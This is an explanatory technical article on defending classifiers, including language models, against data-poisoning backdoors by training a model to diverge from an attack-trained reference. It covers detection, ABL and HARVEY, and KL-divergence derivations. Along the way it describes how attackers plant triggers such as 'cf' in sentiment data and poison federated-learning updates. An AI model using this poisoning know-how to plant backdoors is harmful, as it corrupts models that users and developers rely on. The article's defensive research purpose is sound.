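# Removing backdoors by training a model to disagree with an attack-trained reference model

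## What problem does the technique address, and what are its parts?

Developers often train machine-learning models on data that other people collected. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters a small part of that data to teach the model something its developer never intended. One result is a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give an output the attacker chose when a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. The model behaves normally the rest of the time.

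In one family of methods for removing backdoors, the defender flags inputs that look poisoned and obtains a reference model that shows the attack's behaviour on them. The defender then trains the model being defended to disagree with the reference model on the flagged inputs, while keeping it accurate on clean inputs.

### A backdoor in a sentiment classifier

An attacker can corrupt a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative by inserting the meaningless string "cf" into some negative reviews in the training data and changing their labels to "positive". The string almost never occurs in unaltered reviews, so it reliably predicts the "positive" label in the training data, and the model learns the association. The model then labels nearly any review containing "cf" positive, however negative the rest of the text is. The string is called the trigger, and "positive" is the target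 class, the output the attacker wants. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which presents a defence for language models, used "cf" as one of its triggers on a standard set of sentences labelled by sentiment.

A rare word makes a better trigger than a common one. The 2024 paper *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* compares four trigger words in film reviews, with 5% of the training data poisoned each time. The attack became notably more successful as the trigger went from "strong", the most frequent of the four, to "vigorous", the rarest. This is probably because a common word also appears in many correctly labelled reviews, which weaken the link between the word and the attacker's chosen label. Hu and colleagues also tested a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure and a biblical style of writing as triggers, and attacks on image classifiers often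 use a small patch of pixels.

An attacker can also poison data without falsifying labels. In a clean-label attack, the trigger goes only into examples that already belong to the target class, so a person checking the data finds nothing mislabelled. Clean-label attacks are less efficient, and in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023), attacks that flipped labels needed the fewest poisoned examples. An attack can succeed with a small number of poisoned examples. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019), 100 poisoned examples, 1% of the training data, gave the attacker a success rate of about 95% with the best trigger.

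An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. Developers test a classifier on reviews like those it will process in use, and those reviews do not contain the trigger, so the test never activates the backdoor. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), a clean sentiment classifier scored 92.9% on normal sentences and a backdoored one scored 91.5%, yet the backdoored classifier labelled every negative sentence with a trigger word positive. Someone who has downloaded only the backdoored model has no clean version to compare it with, and would be unlikely to find 91.5% suspicious.

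### Measuring the attack and the repair

Defenders therefore need more than one number.

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class.
- Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger.
- Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the defended model assigns to their true class.

The definition of ASR follows *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) and counts only inputs from classes other than the target. If it also counted reviews that were already positive, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 50% on a balanced test set. Even with this restriction, a classifier with no backdoor can score above zero. The clean classifier in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* labelled 4.2% of the triggered negative sentences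 positive through ordinary mistakes.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a suite of standard tests for attacks and defences, calls recovered accuracy "robust accuracy", and *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls it "poisoned accuracy". It is worth reporting separately because a defence can stop a model from giving the attacker's answer without restoring the right one. Suppose a classifier sorts news articles into four topics, and a tester adds the trigger to 300 articles, 100 from each topic other than the target. The numbers below are invented.

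| Where the 300 triggered articles end up | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Target class | 294 | 6 | 6 |
| True class | 6 | 270 | 90 |
| Some other wrong class | 0 | 24 | 204 |
| ASR | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| Recovered accuracy | 2% | 90% | 30% |

Defences A and B have the same ASR, but the model repaired by B would give users the wrong topic for most triggered articles. The gap can widen as the number of classes grows, and *BackdoorBench* notes that recovering the correct prediction becomes very hard when there are many classes.

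The problem takes a different form with two classes. A triggered negative review that isn't classified as positive must be classified as negative, so on those reviews a low ASR guarantees a high recovered accuracy. But a defended model might have learned to label every review containing "cf" as negative. On a test set of 100 triggered negative reviews and 100 triggered positive ones, that model would have an ASR of 0% and a recovered accuracy of 50%, no better than chance. The trigger still controls the output, but it now produces a negative label instead of a positive one, which testers will miss if they leave out the triggered positive reviews.

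*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported attack success rate (ASR), while only about 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. ASR alone is not enough to judge a defence, because a model that gives the same harmless answer to every input would have a perfect ASR of 0%.

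### Federated learning

Backdoors also threaten federated learning, a way of training one shared model on data that stay with their owners, for instance on the phones where people type their messages. A central server keeps the shared model, known as the global model, and the participants are its clients. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, set out the procedure. In round $t$ the server sends the current global model $G^t$ to $m$ of its $n$ clients. Each chosen client $i$ trains its copy on private data, which gives a local model $L_i^{t+1}$, and returns the difference between the two, its update. The server then averages the updates into a new global model,

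$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right),$$

where $\eta$ sets how far the global model moves in a round; at $\eta = n/m$ it becomes simply the average of the local models. The training data never leave the clients' devices, so the server cannot search them for triggers, and a protocol called secure aggregation can hide each client's individual update as well. A malicious client can take part like any other and send an update that carries a backdoor. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for such attacks, includes a federated version of the sentiment case, in which the attacker puts a fixed sentence at the start of tweets and makes "positive" the target class.

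### Comparing the outputs of two models

To train one model to disagree with another, a defender needs a measure of disagreement. Classifiers supply more to work with than a bare label. For each class $k$ the model computes a score $z_k$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Logits of 4.6 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 at $T=1$, but about 0.76 and 0.24 at $T=4$.

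In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model gives for the same inputs, instead of learning from labels alone. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) uses a large teacher and a small student, with the teacher's probabilities as "soft targets".

The usual measure of how far apart the two sets of probabilities are is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same classes,

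$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P(k)\,\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric: swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the result. Suppose that for a scathing review containing "cf" a backdoored reference model gives $R = (0.99, 0.01)$ for positive and negative, and a repaired model gives $M = (0.10, 0.90)$. With natural logarithms,

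$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R \,\|\, M) = 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.10} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.90} \approx 2.27 - 0.04 \approx 2.22,$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, R) = 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.99} + 0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.01} \approx -0.23 + 4.05 = 3.82.$$

The removal technique makes this quantity large only on inputs that look poisoned, whereas ordinary distillation makes it small. Published methods differ in which model comes first in the formula, and the choice affects how training proceeds.

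### The three steps

The main model is the one the defender wants to repair or protect, and it learns to disagree with a second model, called the attack reference.

1. A detector goes through the available inputs and marks those that are probably poisoned. These make up the flagged set, which includes any clean inputs the detector has marked by mistake.
2. The defender obtains an attack reference, a model that gives the attacker's output on the flagged inputs.
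3. The defender trains the main model to diverge from the attack reference on the flagged set, and at the same time to stay accurate on clean inputs.

The method of Hu and colleagues contains all three. Their setting is a user who has downloaded a language model from an untrusted source and has a small number of clean, labelled examples but no access to the original training data. The detector looks for unusual internal activity as inputs pass through the model. The downloaded model itself, frozen, becomes the attack reference $R$. A copy of it becomes the main model $M$, and the defender trains only a small set of added weights in that copy, which is much cheaper than retraining the whole. Training minimises

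$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_{\mathrm{asr}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x') \,\|\, R(x')\big) + \lambda_{\mathrm{acc}}\, \mathrm{CE}\big(M(x), y\big),$$

where $x'$ is a flagged input and $x$ a clean one with true label $y$. The first term is the divergence loss. Because of its minus sign, the total falls as the two models move apart. The second is the preservation loss; CE stands for cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The two weights $\lambda$ set the balance between them.

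The divergence loss does not depend on the true class of a flagged input. It rewards the main model for moving away from the attacker's answer, whatever the model predicts instead, so the model has to rely on what it has learned from clean inputs to return to the correct answer. Recovered accuracy is therefore especially important for this technique.

Defenders have obtained the attack reference in different ways:

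- They can train a new model on the flagged inputs. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, build a strongly backdoored model by training it repeatedly on the most suspicious examples and making it unlearn those that look clean. They use it to sort the data, however, and not as something for the main model to diverge from.
- They can train a model on the whole poisoned dataset and stop early, in the hope that it has picked up the backdoor but little of the ordinary task. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a defence of this type called CBD, short for Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense. In the set-up of *Mendata* (2023), CBD trains the backdoored model for 5 passes through the data and the clean one for 100. CBD reduces the information that the two models' internal representations share, so it is a close relative of the KL version and not an instance of it.
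- They can freeze a copy of the compromised model, as Hu and colleagues do. The same device appears in general machine unlearning, the study of how to make a trained model lose the influence of chosen examples. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, train a student to move away from a frozen copy of the original model on the examples to forget and to stay close to it on the rest.

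A frozen reference copy keeps both the original model's competence and its backdoor, so every clean input in the flagged set pushes the main model away from an answer that was probably right. An early-stopped reference gives fewer right answers to be pushed away from, but it may not have learned the backdoor cleanly.

One alternative is to delete the flagged data and retrain from scratch, as Zhao and Wressnegger do in their final step. This removes the influence of everything deleted but requires the original data and a full training run. Another is to train the model to imitate a clean teacher. In *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the server trains the global model to match CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text. This gives training a definite goal but only helps if the teacher is free of the backdoor.

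Even a compromised model can serve as the teacher if its inputs don't contain the trigger. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) partly re-randomise a student's weights and train it to imitate the suspicious model on clean images, which don't activate the backdoor. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the frozen poisoned model receives a prompt without the trigger, and the student learns to give the same predictions when the trigger is present. These predictions give the student a target to match, which the divergence loss does not provide, but the defender must first identify the trigger.

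The technique has no settled name. Hu and colleagues call their version "detection-guided unlearning" and describe it as a new use of distillation. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, use the term "knowledge decoupling" for a closely related method. They attach a small decoy branch to the network before training and let it learn the backdoor. They push the main network's features and predictions away from the decoy's on every training example, then discard the decoy at the end. Their method uses no flagged set, and it measures distance with cosine similarity and Euclidean distance instead of KL divergence.

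## How are malicious inputs flagged and the attack reference trained?

A neural network usually learns a backdoor sooner than it learns its real task. Defenders use this to flag the training examples that a model fits suspiciously early, and to train an attack reference that has learned the backdoor and little else. The flagged set usually contains some clean inputs, which do more damage under a divergence loss than in a defence that only deletes flagged inputs.

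### Why networks often learn the backdoor first

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, compared how quickly models learn poisoned and clean images, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They poisoned 10% of the images with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the cross-entropy loss during training. For six of the nine attacks, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs, or passes through the data. The loss on clean images fell much more slowly. The more successful an attack was, the faster the model learned it. In a separate test with one attack, the loss on poisoned images fell faster as their share of the data rose from 1% to 10%.

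To recognise a cat, a network has to combine many features that differ from one photograph to the next. A typical trigger looks much the same every time and always comes with the same label, so it is an easy shortcut. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid making triggers this easy to learn, because a harder one would either fail or need many more poisoned examples.

Networks don't always learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. *BackdoorBench* found that poisoned images had a lower loss than clean ones under most attacks, but not in some cases with BadNets, which stamps a small patch on the image. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) compared seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that the network learned some of them faster than clean images and others more slowly. Its detector, BaDLoss, therefore looks for examples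 learned either unusually fast or unusually slowly. It records every example's loss over 30 epochs, compares the record with those of 250 images known to be clean, and discards the 40% of examples that differ most. With all seven attacks in the data at once, BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) to 8%, compared with an average of 64% for the existing defences tested.

How quickly the network learns a backdoor affects the attack reference as well as the detector. If the network learns slowly, a reference that stops training early may not contain the backdoor, and the main model then has nothing useful to diverge from.

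### Isolation and gradient ascent in Anti-Backdoor Learning

Much of the later work starts from ABL, a defence that Li and colleagues built on early learning. They found it ineffective to train for a few epochs and then delete the examples with the lowest loss. Some poisoned examples still have a high loss at that stage, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If training continues for longer, many clean images reach a low loss too. In a test with BadNets on CIFAR-10, after 20 epochs of ordinary training, only 26% of the images in the lowest-loss 1% were poisoned.

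ABL widens the gap between the two groups by changing the loss for the first 20 epochs. If $\ell$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on an example, the new loss is

$$\mathrm{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

Training lowers an example's loss as usual while it is above 0.5. Once the loss drops below 0.5, its sign in the training objective flips, so training raises it again. Clean examples therefore tend to stay near the threshold, while poisoned ones, whose loss falls much faster, drop well below it. With this change, every isolated image in the BadNets test was poisoned, on CIFAR-10 and on two other image datasets.

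By this time the model has already learned the backdoor. ABL trains it for another 60 epochs on the full dataset to raise its clean accuracy, and then for a final 20 epochs it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}\big[\ell(M(x), y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{flagged}}\big[\ell(M(x'), y')\big],$$

where $y'$ is the label that a flagged example carries in the dataset. The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the attacker's label, a procedure known as gradient ascent.

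This is closely related to the divergence loss, because cross-entropy against a label that puts all its probability on one class equals the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y' \,\|\, M(x'))$. ABL thus pushes the main model away from the attacker's labels, while the methods with an attack reference push it away from the reference's predictions. ABL doesn't need a reference, but it does need the poisoned training data with the false labels still attached.

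Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average ASR from 97.7% to 7.7%, while average clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%. ABL was less effective against triggers that blend into the picture. An attack that overlays a faint pattern on the whole image still had an ASR of 16%, and another that combines features of ordinary images still had 30%. Li and colleagues suspect that overlays are harder to isolate because clean photographs can contain similar patterns.

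ABL isolated 500 images in these tests, while about 5,000 were poisoned. When Li and colleagues deleted the 500 from the BadNets dataset and retrained from scratch, the ASR stayed at 100% because thousands of poisoned images remained. Gradient ascent on the same 500 lowered it to 3%. A small flagged set can therefore be enough for a defence that pushes the model away from the attack, if nearly every image in the set is poisoned. Isolating more images, up to 20% of the dataset, lowered the ASR further but reduced clean accuracy, because more clean images went through gradient ascent.

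### HARVEY: a backdoored model as a detector

Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, tries to find all the poisoned examples instead of a small, pure sample. To do this, it uses a backdoored reference model, which they argue is easier to obtain and more useful than a clean one.

In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) looked for examples that were probably clean, rather than poisoned ones. They first train most of the network without labels, so that it represents a poisoned photograph of a dog much like other photographs of dogs, even if the photograph is labelled "aeroplane". They then train the last layers with the labels. Because an aeroplane label on a dog is hard to fit at this stage, they treat examples with a high loss as suspect and the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as credible.

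According to Zhao and Wressnegger, this approach is weak because the losses can't reliably distinguish difficult clean images from mislabelled ones until the network has learned the real task well. When they tested it on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ASR was 100% for all six attacks, and the half of the data that the method kept included more than 95% of the poisoned images each time. Learning a backdoor is far simpler than learning the real task, and even a small network can do it.

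HARVEY scores each example with reverse cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy is $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the model gives to the example's label, and it has no upper limit. The reverse version swaps the roles of the prediction $p$ and the label distribution $q$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RCE}} = -\sum_k p(k)\log q(k).$$

The label distribution puts probability 1 on the given label and a tiny value $\epsilon$ on every other class. With $C = -\log\epsilon$, the sum reduces to

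$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RCE}} = C\,\big(1 - p(y)\big),$$

which always lies between 0 and $C$. HARVEY treats examples that score below $C/2$ as poisoned. In other words, it flags an example whenever the backdoored reference gives more than 50% probability to its label, and the defender doesn't have to guess how much of the data is poisoned.

Training has four stages.

1. A temporary model trains on the whole dataset for 20 epochs. The half of the examples with the lowest scores becomes the first suspicious set.
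2. The reference starts from random weights and goes through 20 rounds. In each round it trains on the suspicious set for ten epochs, using the sign-flipping loss from ABL with a much lower threshold of 0.01. It then spends one epoch unlearning the presumed clean examples by gradient ascent, but only those it classifies correctly. HARVEY rescores the whole dataset with the updated reference, and the lowest-scoring half of the flagged examples forms the next suspicious set.
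3. By the last round, the reference is so biased towards the target class that it also gives low scores to clean members of that class. HARVEY goes back to the reference from the first round, which can still tell these apart from poisoned examples, and uses it to return clean examples to the training data.
4. A new model trains for 100 epochs on the remaining data with ordinary cross-entropy.

HARVEY removes the backdoor by deleting data and retraining, without a divergence loss. Its results are evidence that a defender can train a good attack reference, but they do not show that diverging from one removes backdoors.

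Zhao and Wressnegger tested six attacks. BadNets and Trojan add a small patch, Blend overlays a faint image, and CLB is a clean-label attack. IAB generates a different trigger for each image, and WaNet warps the image slightly. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data in every attack except CLB. CLB altered half of the target class on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (a set of German traffic signs), and all of it on Tiny-ImageNet. Each accuracy cell in the table gives clean accuracy without a defence and then with HARVEY. Without a defence, every attack had an ASR above 99%.

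| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB ASR | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet ASR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets | 93.8 → 93.3% | 0.56% | 98.0 → 96.9% | 0.00% | 57.0 → 57.8% | 0.00% |
| Trojan | 93.6 → 94.0% | 0.93% | 97.1 → 97.1% | 0.00% | 56.7 → 57.3% | 0.06% |
| Blend | 94.0 → 93.4% | 0.58% | 96.5 → 96.3% | 0.00% | 56.9 → 56.5% | 0.07% |
| CLB | 94.3 → 93.5% | 0.49% | 97.2 → 96.3% | 0.00% | 57.4 → 57.4% | 0.00% |
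| IAB | 93.6 → 93.1% | 0.77% | 97.6 → 96.6% | 0.01% | 57.2 → 57.2% | 0.02% |
| WaNet | 93.4 → 93.6% | 1.22% | 97.1 → 96.3% | 0.00% | 56.7 → 56.3% | 0.48% |

The CIFAR-10 and GTSRB figures come from ResNet18, a medium-sized image network. On a much smaller network, the ASR was still below 2% for every attack. ABL was far less consistent in the same tests, even though Zhao and Wressnegger chose the best of six values of $\gamma$ for it each time. It left an ASR of 56% for WaNet on CIFAR-10 and nearly 100% for Blend on Tiny-ImageNet. HARVEY took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training and 0.56 for ABL.

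Zhao and Wressnegger measured clean accuracy and ASR but not recovered accuracy. However, a plot of the final model's internal features for the Blend attack suggests that poisoned images return to their original classes.

HARVEY was also tested on a dataset partly filled with copies of a single clean image, which is as easy to learn as a trigger. The copies were meant to mislead the reference. HARVEY still kept the ASR below 3%. Clean accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, partly because the copies replaced varied images that the final model could have learned from.

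HARVEY flags many clean images along with the poisoned ones. In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, it caught all 5,000 poisoned images, but only 56% of the images it flagged were poisoned. It must also have discarded about 4,000 clean images, roughly 9% of all the clean ones. Across the six attacks on that network, an average of 66% of flagged images were poisoned, compared with 88% on GTSRB and 91% on Tiny-ImageNet.

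Deleting 4,000 clean images out of 45,000 does little harm, because the model can learn much the same things from the rest. Clean accuracy in the BadNets test fell by only half a percentage point. If a defender used the same flagged set for a divergence loss, however, each of those 4,000 images could push the main model away from a correct answer.

### When to stop, what to unlearn and which labels to use

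A defender has to decide when to stop training the attack reference, because a reference trained for too long also learns the real task. Zhao and Wressnegger describe the number of epochs as a sensitive setting in CBD, the early-stopping defence that works on internal features. CBD's developers chose 3, 5 or 8 epochs for the backdoored model depending on the attack, but a real defender doesn't know which attack to tune for.

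The timing of the flagging matters less if the loss is changed. Li and colleagues had ABL isolate its flagged set at epoch 20, 30 or 40 instead of 10, and the defence worked about equally well each time. Their sign-flipping loss keeps clean examples from reaching a low loss, so the gap in loss between clean and poisoned examples lasts longer.

Another way to keep the reference model from learning the real task is to make it unlearn clean examples. When Zhao and Wressnegger left this step out of HARVEY, the reference sorted the data less accurately. The final model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from about 93% to between 81% and 88%, and WaNet's attack success rate rose from 1% to 8%. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) similarly makes a backdoored model unlearn the examples already identified as clean, then trains it again on the rest of the poisoned data.

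If the flagged set contains only poisoned examples, a new reference model trained on it may not learn the trigger. In an attack with one target class, all of these examples have the same label, so the model can fit them by predicting that label for every input. HARVEY guards against this by adding some low-scoring examples from any missing class, so that each class keeps at least 1% of its original examples.

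The available labels also limit what a defender can do. A defender who holds the poisoned training data has the attacker's false labels and can use them to compute losses and to train a reference from scratch, but one who has only downloaded a finished model lacks those labels. The detector of Hu and colleagues, built for that second situation, needs no labels for the inputs it flags. Other signals can also work without labels. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) describes a detector that brightens an image by multiplying its pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it tends to when a trigger is present.

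A defender without labels could train a new reference using the compromised model's predictions as labels. Triggered inputs would get the attacker's answer, and clean ones would mostly get the right answer. The new reference would then behave much like the compromised model on the flagged set, so training it would have little advantage over freezing a copy of that model, as Hu and colleagues do.

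### When most of the flagged set is clean

Even an accurate detector can produce a flagged set with a large share of clean inputs. Hu and colleagues' detector missed 6.34% of poisoned inputs on average (false acceptance) and flagged 5.90% of clean ones (false rejection). At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 inputs were poisoned, it would flag about 94 of the poisoned inputs and 53 of the 900 clean ones, so about 36% of the flagged inputs would be clean.

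If only 10 of the 1,000 inputs are poisoned, the detector flags about 9 of them together with 58 clean ones, and 86% of the flagged set is clean. The detector is no worse than before, but it now has far more clean inputs to make mistakes on. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the inputs is poisoned, the clean share of the flagged set is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,r}{(1-\pi)\,r + \pi\,(1-a)},$$

where $a$ is the false acceptance rate and $r$ the false rejection rate.

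| Poisoned inputs per 1,000 | Poisoned and flagged | Clean but flagged | Clean share of flagged set |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 187 | 47 | 20% |
| 100 | 94 | 53 | 36% |
| 50 | 47 | 56 | 54% |
| 10 | 9 | 58 | 86% |
| 0 | 0 | 59 | 100% |

At these error rates, most flagged inputs are clean whenever fewer than about 6% of all inputs are poisoned. But four of the six attacks that Li and colleagues tested at low poisoning rates had an ASR of nearly 100% with only 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned. For a model already in use, the relevant number is the share of incoming inputs that contain the trigger, which an attacker can keep very low by using the backdoor sparingly.

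These mistakes affect the attack reference differently depending on how the defender makes it. For the sentiment classifier with the trigger "cf", the defender might train a new reference on the flagged reviews with their original labels. If 94 of those reviews are poisoned and 53 are clean, the reference probably learns the link between "cf" and "positive" quickly, but it also starts to learn ordinary sentiment from the clean reviews, whose labels are correct. If 9 are poisoned and 58 are clean, most of what it can learn is ordinary sentiment, and it may not reliably pick up the backdoor. It would then be closer to a weak clean classifier than to an attack reference.

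A frozen copy of the compromised model needs no training, so clean inputs in the flagged set don't affect it. They do harm the main model, though. Suppose the detector wrongly flags a scathing review that has no trigger, and the frozen reference gives it a 95% probability of being negative. The divergence loss then pushes the main model towards the only other answer, "positive", which is wrong. When 36% or 86% of the flagged set is clean, that share of the examples in the divergence loss pushes the main model in the wrong direction.

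The preservation loss may undo much of the damage from wrongly flagged clean inputs if its clean examples resemble them. But if the detector tends to flag one unusual kind of clean input, such as reviews in an old-fashioned style, the clean data may contain few similar examples to protect them. An attack reference that has learned almost nothing but the backdoor would also limit the harm, because fewer of its predictions on clean inputs would be right.

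When a dataset contains no poison, HARVEY still flags and deletes some examples, but on clean CIFAR-10 data this lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. In that case, the 59 flagged inputs in the last row of the table would all be clean, so a divergence loss with a frozen reference would move the main model away from mostly correct answers even though there would be no backdoor to remove.

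A stricter threshold makes the flagged set purer, and the threshold must be very strict when poison is rare. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are poisoned and the detector misses the same share of them, it can flag only about one of the 990 clean inputs if 90% of the flagged set is to be poisoned. That requires a false rejection rate of roughly 0.1%, compared with 5.90%. In practice, such a strict threshold would also miss more of the poison. ABL makes this tradeoff, flagging only a tenth of the poisoned images when 10% of the data is poisoned, which is still enough to unlearn many backdoors.

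## What does maximising KL divergence make the main model do?

With a flagged set and an attack reference, the defender can train the main model towards two goals at once. Let $p$ be the probabilities that the main model $M$ gives for a flagged input $x'$, and let $r$ be the attack reference's probabilities for the same input. The general loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(M(x), y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{flagged}}\big[D(p, r)\big].$$

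$D$ is the KL divergence in one of its two directions, and $\lambda$ weights it against the preservation loss. Kurmanji and colleagues use $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p)$ in their unlearning method, while Hu and colleagues use $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r)$. The two directions affect training differently.

### How each direction changes the predictions

Training changes the network's weights, which changes the logits it computes for each class. The gradient of the divergence with respect to a logit $z_i$ tells us how fast the divergence grows as that logit rises. When training maximises the divergence, it raises logits with a positive gradient and lowers those with a negative one. At temperature 1, the gradients are

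$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p)}{\partial z_i} = p_i - r_i,$$

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r)}{\partial z_i} = p_i\left[\log\frac{p_i}{r_i} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r)\right].$$

Maximising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p)$ raises a class's logit if the main model gives the class more probability than the reference does, and lowers it if the main model gives it less, so existing differences grow. With $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r)$, the update depends on the ratio $p_i/r_i$, so classes to which the reference gives very little probability are raised more strongly. The gradient is also multiplied by $p_i$, so the logit of a class with almost no probability in the main model hardly changes.

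Suppose a classifier sorts articles into world news, sport and business, and the attacker's target class is world news. For an article about a football match that contains the trigger, the reference gives $r = (0.98, 0.015, 0.005)$, in that order. If training has brought the main model to $p = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$, the gradients are:

| Class | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p)$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r)$ |
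|---|---:|---:|
| World news (target) | −0.48 | −1.01 |
| Sport (true) | 0.235 | 0.37 |
| Business | 0.245 | 0.64 |

Maximising the KL divergence in either direction lowers the main model's probability for world news. But maximising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r)$ raises the probability of business almost twice as fast as that of sport, because the reference model assigned business the lowest probability.

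These formulas have three consequences, which are derived mathematically and are not experimental findings. The derivations treat the logits of a single input as if they could move freely. In a real network, all inputs share the same weights, so the preservation loss also affects the final logits of the flagged inputs.

### Derivation 1: an exact copy doesn't move by itself

If $p = r$, both gradients are zero for every class. The divergence loss therefore can't update a main model that starts as an exact copy of the attack reference until something else changes the model's outputs.

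The preservation loss can make the two models differ, since its gradient on clean inputs is rarely exactly zero, and so can random noise in training. Once they differ slightly, the divergence loss enlarges the difference, but slowly if the reference is very confident. In the example, lowering the main model's logit for world news by 0.1 reduces that class's probability from 0.98 to about 0.978. The gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p)$ with respect to that logit is then about −0.002, compared with −0.48 once the probability has fallen to 0.5.

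Kurmanji and colleagues start the student as an exact copy of the frozen teacher and begin training with a pass that only maximises the divergence between them. Maximising the divergence alone reduced performance on both the data they wanted the student to forget and the data they wanted it to keep. A likely reason the student moves at all, despite starting as an exact copy, is that their networks use batch normalisation, which rescales internal signals using the current batch during training and stored averages afterwards. If the frozen teacher runs with stored averages, its predictions differ slightly from the student's from the first batch.

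The first push can also make the main model more certain of world news than the reference is, in which case the divergence loss increases that certainty further. This could be a problem with a separately trained reference, particularly one whose training stopped early and which is less confident than a fully trained compromised model. If the main model gives world news a probability of 0.999 and the reference gives it 0.98, the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p)$ for world news is +0.019, so the divergence loss strengthens the attacker's answer, at least until the preservation loss or something else reverses this.

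### Derivation 2: only one of the two divergences has an upper limit

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p)$ contains the term $r_t \log(r_t/p_t)$ for the target class $t$, which grows without limit as $p_t$ falls towards zero. When $p_t$ is close to zero, the gradient for the target logit is close to $-r_t$, or −0.98 in the example, so training keeps lowering that logit just as strongly after the model has stopped predicting the attacker's target class.

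Maximising KL divergence leaves the total loss with no minimum, because a large enough divergence can outweigh any rise in the preservation loss. The objective has no point at which the backdoor is sufficiently removed, so clean accuracy depends on $\lambda$, the learning rate and the number of steps.

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r)$ can't exceed $\log(1/\min_i r_i)$, which is $\log 200 \approx 5.30$ in the example. Its gradient also fades as the main model becomes certain of any one class. Both properties make training less likely to diverge, but the bound does not guarantee good clean accuracy. With $\lambda = 1$, a main model that starts as a copy could raise its average preservation loss by up to 5.30 without raising the total loss above its starting value. For comparison, a classifier that guesses evenly among three topics has a cross-entropy of only 1.10.

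### Derivation 3: the maximum can be a wrong answer

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r)$ is largest when the main model puts all its probability on the class to which the reference model gives the lowest probability. For the football article, that class is business.

| Main model's prediction | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p)$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r)$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same as the reference | 0 | 0 |
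| Equal probability for all three | 0.99 | 2.07 |
| Certain of sport (true class) | ∞ | 4.20 |
| Certain of business | ∞ | 5.30 |
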